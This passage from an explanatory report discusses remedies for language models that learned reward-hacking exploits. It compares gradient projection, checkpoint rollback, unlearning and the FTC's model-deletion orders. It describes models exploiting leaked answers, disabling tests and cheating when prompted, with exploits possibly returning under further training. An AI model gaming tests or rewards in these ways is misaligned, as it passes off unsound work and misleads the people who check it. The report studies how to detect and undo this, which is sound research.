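Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer. The table shows the true reward, measured without the leak.

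| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| $K = 1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| $K = 5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| $K = 10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the policy relied on the leak within about 50 steps and eventually couldn't solve anything without it. Two other methods for stabilising training also ended with nothing solved without the leak. With $K$ at 5 or 10, the policy avoided the exploit only until about step 200. Judging by the batch settings, two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the last column probably stops just before the exploitation starts. After 400 steps with $K = 1$, the proxy reward was still below the level that marks full exploitation.

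The projection therefore seems to delay exploits, perhaps for long enough to be useful. But the comparison didn't include a projection onto random directions, so it doesn't show whether the directions need to come from clean data. Any tight limit on how the model can change might slow an exploit. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one type of loophole.

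### Going back and training again

If an exploit has spread through a model's ordinary parameters, the most dependable repair is to return to a checkpoint saved before the contamination and resume training without the tainted data. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend this for copyrighted material that a developer had no right to use. They suggest saving checkpoints often, so that a developer can restart from the last clean one instead of trying to remove the data's influence from the finished model.

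The developer should use the provenance record, rather than the model's behavior, to choose which checkpoint to return to. In Countdown-Code, the model might look clean at the checkpoint between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the exploits would probably return once reinforcement learning resumed.

Going back can also take a lot of work when other models have learned from the contaminated one. In the example with models A, B and C, the developer would have to remove the 120 exploits and train A again from the base model. Model B's dataset contains 5,000 attempts by the old A, so the developer would need to replace or drop those before retraining B, and then do the same for C. Dropping them avoids having to generate new attempts but leaves B and C with half as much data each.

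Training on clean data worked well in Countdown-Code, but retraining depends on how thoroughly the developer finds the tainted examples. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, a developer who removed only the labeled exploits would still have a dataset that was 44 percent exploits. Doing nothing and training on that dataset were the only two approaches that left the exploit rate above about 5 percent even without a prompt to cheat.

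A retrained model can also behave differently from the old one, so products built around the old model may stop working properly, as LaLonde notes in *Explaining model disgorgement*. Developers can reduce this risk by training several smaller models on separate parts of the data and combining them, so that only those trained on a tainted part need replacing. Like GRAFT, this requires planning before anyone knows which data is bad.

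### Unlearning, and whether the behaviour returns

*Unlearning* changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In its simplest form, gradient ascent, the developer runs training backwards on the tainted examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L(x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $L(x)$ is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to example $x$. Gradient ascent makes $x$ less likely by adding the gradient, which ordinary training subtracts to make $x$ more likely.

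Gradient ascent on a tainted example takes little compute, but it targets the text of the example instead of the tendency behind it. If an agent wrote forty lines of sound code and then disabled a test, gradient ascent on the whole trajectory also makes the sound code less likely, and the model may still disable tests in some other way. Ward and colleagues included gradient ascent in their Qwen3-32B comparison, applying it to the labeled exploits while the model learned from everything else. Without the prompt to cheat, it was one of many methods with exploit rates below about 5 percent.

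A low exploit rate under normal conditions doesn't establish that the behaviour is gone. The model trained on perfectly filtered data rarely cheated on its own, but did so on about 30 percent of tasks when prompted. The original model did the same, so the behaviour didn't come from the new dataset. Removing tainted data can at best prevent new learning, not undo what the model learned earlier.

Further training can also bring out a hidden tendency, as it did in Countdown-Code. The zero exploits in the 32-billion-parameter test show resistance to only one prompt. Ward and colleagues didn't train their repaired models any further, so the test doesn't show whether exploits would return if the models were trained in a new environment that rewarded them.

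A developer could test for this by training the repaired model and an otherwise identical model that was never rewarded for the exploit, using reinforcement learning in an isolated environment with the loophole left open. If the repaired model learns the exploit sooner, some effect of the old credit probably remains. The comparison would need several runs of each model, because other training choices also affect the timing.

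Under ideal unlearning, the modified model gives every possible output with the same probability as a model retrained without the data. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that even this wouldn't undo a copyright infringement, because the infringement was complete once the developer copied the work. A developer removing an exploit cares about the model's future behavior, so matching the retrained model's outputs would come close to success. But two models with the same outputs can have different parameters, so they might respond differently to further training.

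### Orders to delete models

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models outright, a remedy lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. Mintz (2024) quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, who argued that companies that collect data illegally shouldn't profit from the data or from "any algorithm developed using it".

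A fuller example is the 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed facial recognition. According to the complaint, the company let users believe they could keep facial recognition off their photos, and it kept photos it had promised to delete. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts, and 90 days to delete numerical descriptions of users' faces made without their consent and every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

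The phrase "in whole or in part" resembles the any-ancestor rule, since it sets no minimum share. Similar wording would require deleting model A because of 120 exploits in 10,000 attempts, and arguably B and C too. The order also makes no deduction for lawful work, so despite its name the remedy is closer to forfeiture than to disgorgement, which the Supreme Court limited to net profits in *Liu*.

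The FTC had previously fined companies but let them keep their algorithms. Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion over privacy violations, as JOLT Digest recounts. The *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" because the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", though Chopra regretted that it didn't also have to pay a penalty. A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to both pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms derived from children's data, according to Kohne, a lawyer at Akin Gump.

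Everalbum survived the deletion under a new name, Paravision. In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision confirmed that it had deleted the required material. It also reported that it had trained the technology it was selling only on public datasets, purchased images and data from consenting employees, and that the technology still ranked among the best in the world. The report doesn't show how much the company's earlier work with users' photos had helped it build the replacement.

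### When deletion takes too much

Deleting a model can destroy far more value than the wrongdoer gained. LaLonde points out that removing only the effect of certain data is often so difficult that an order to do it amounts to an order to destroy the model, and he sees a need for a narrower remedy. If 1.2 percent of a model's training attempts were exploits and they had almost no influence on its behaviour, deleting the model would also discard what it learned from the other 98.8 percent. The majority in *Waya* objected to a similar disproportion in *R v Shabir*.

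Deletion can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Customers may have built products on the model, and hospitals or schools may depend on those products. A court order to hand over money usually doesn't affect the person's customers, but a deleted model stops working for everyone.

The main argument for deleting the model is that it keeps the benefit of the data after the data is gone. Utsunomiya and colleagues rely on the *head start* doctrine, under which a company may not keep a lead gained through a wrongful shortcut. In a 1990 trade secrets case, a US court approved an injunction to neutralise such a lead. They argue that if a developer who is caught only has to delete the dataset, breaking the rules becomes a reasonable business strategy.

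This is a good argument against deleting only the data, and it also applies to exploits. But it doesn't require deleting everything the model learned, and Utsunomiya and colleagues favour returning to an earlier checkpoint. Their point about deterrence also concerns the company's incentives. Deleting a policy teaches it nothing, so a developer should choose whichever repair leaves the best model, however mild that repair is.

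Deletion has the advantage of being easy to verify. An executive can swear that a company has destroyed certain files, and an inspector can check. Nobody can yet certify with the same confidence that particular examples no longer influence a model's parameters. This difference may justify deletion when a model could do serious harm and the evidence that a repair worked is weak.

A deletion order is also incomplete if copies or derived products survive elsewhere. In its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC required the company to delete facial recognition images and any algorithms built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The equivalent for a model tainted by an exploit is to notify everyone who received its outputs as training data.

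Some recipients of tainted data delete the models they trained on it even when no one accuses them of wrongdoing. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without the users' knowledge. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. Clarifai resembled a good-faith purchaser, but its models had still learned from the photos.

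The FTC may now be less willing to order deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He kept the option open but added that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem", according to Law360. The White House has also told the agency to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", as Hogan Lovells notes.

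Meador's standard is sensible for developers. If the clean twin and the suspect model behave alike, and still do after further training, deleting the suspect model would solve little. If they differ, the developer can keep the suspect model running under close monitoring while training a replacement, and set a date for retiring the suspect model, much as the FTC gave Everalbum 90 days. This gives innocent users time to move, but it is acceptable only if the exploits are unlikely to cause serious harm in the meantime.
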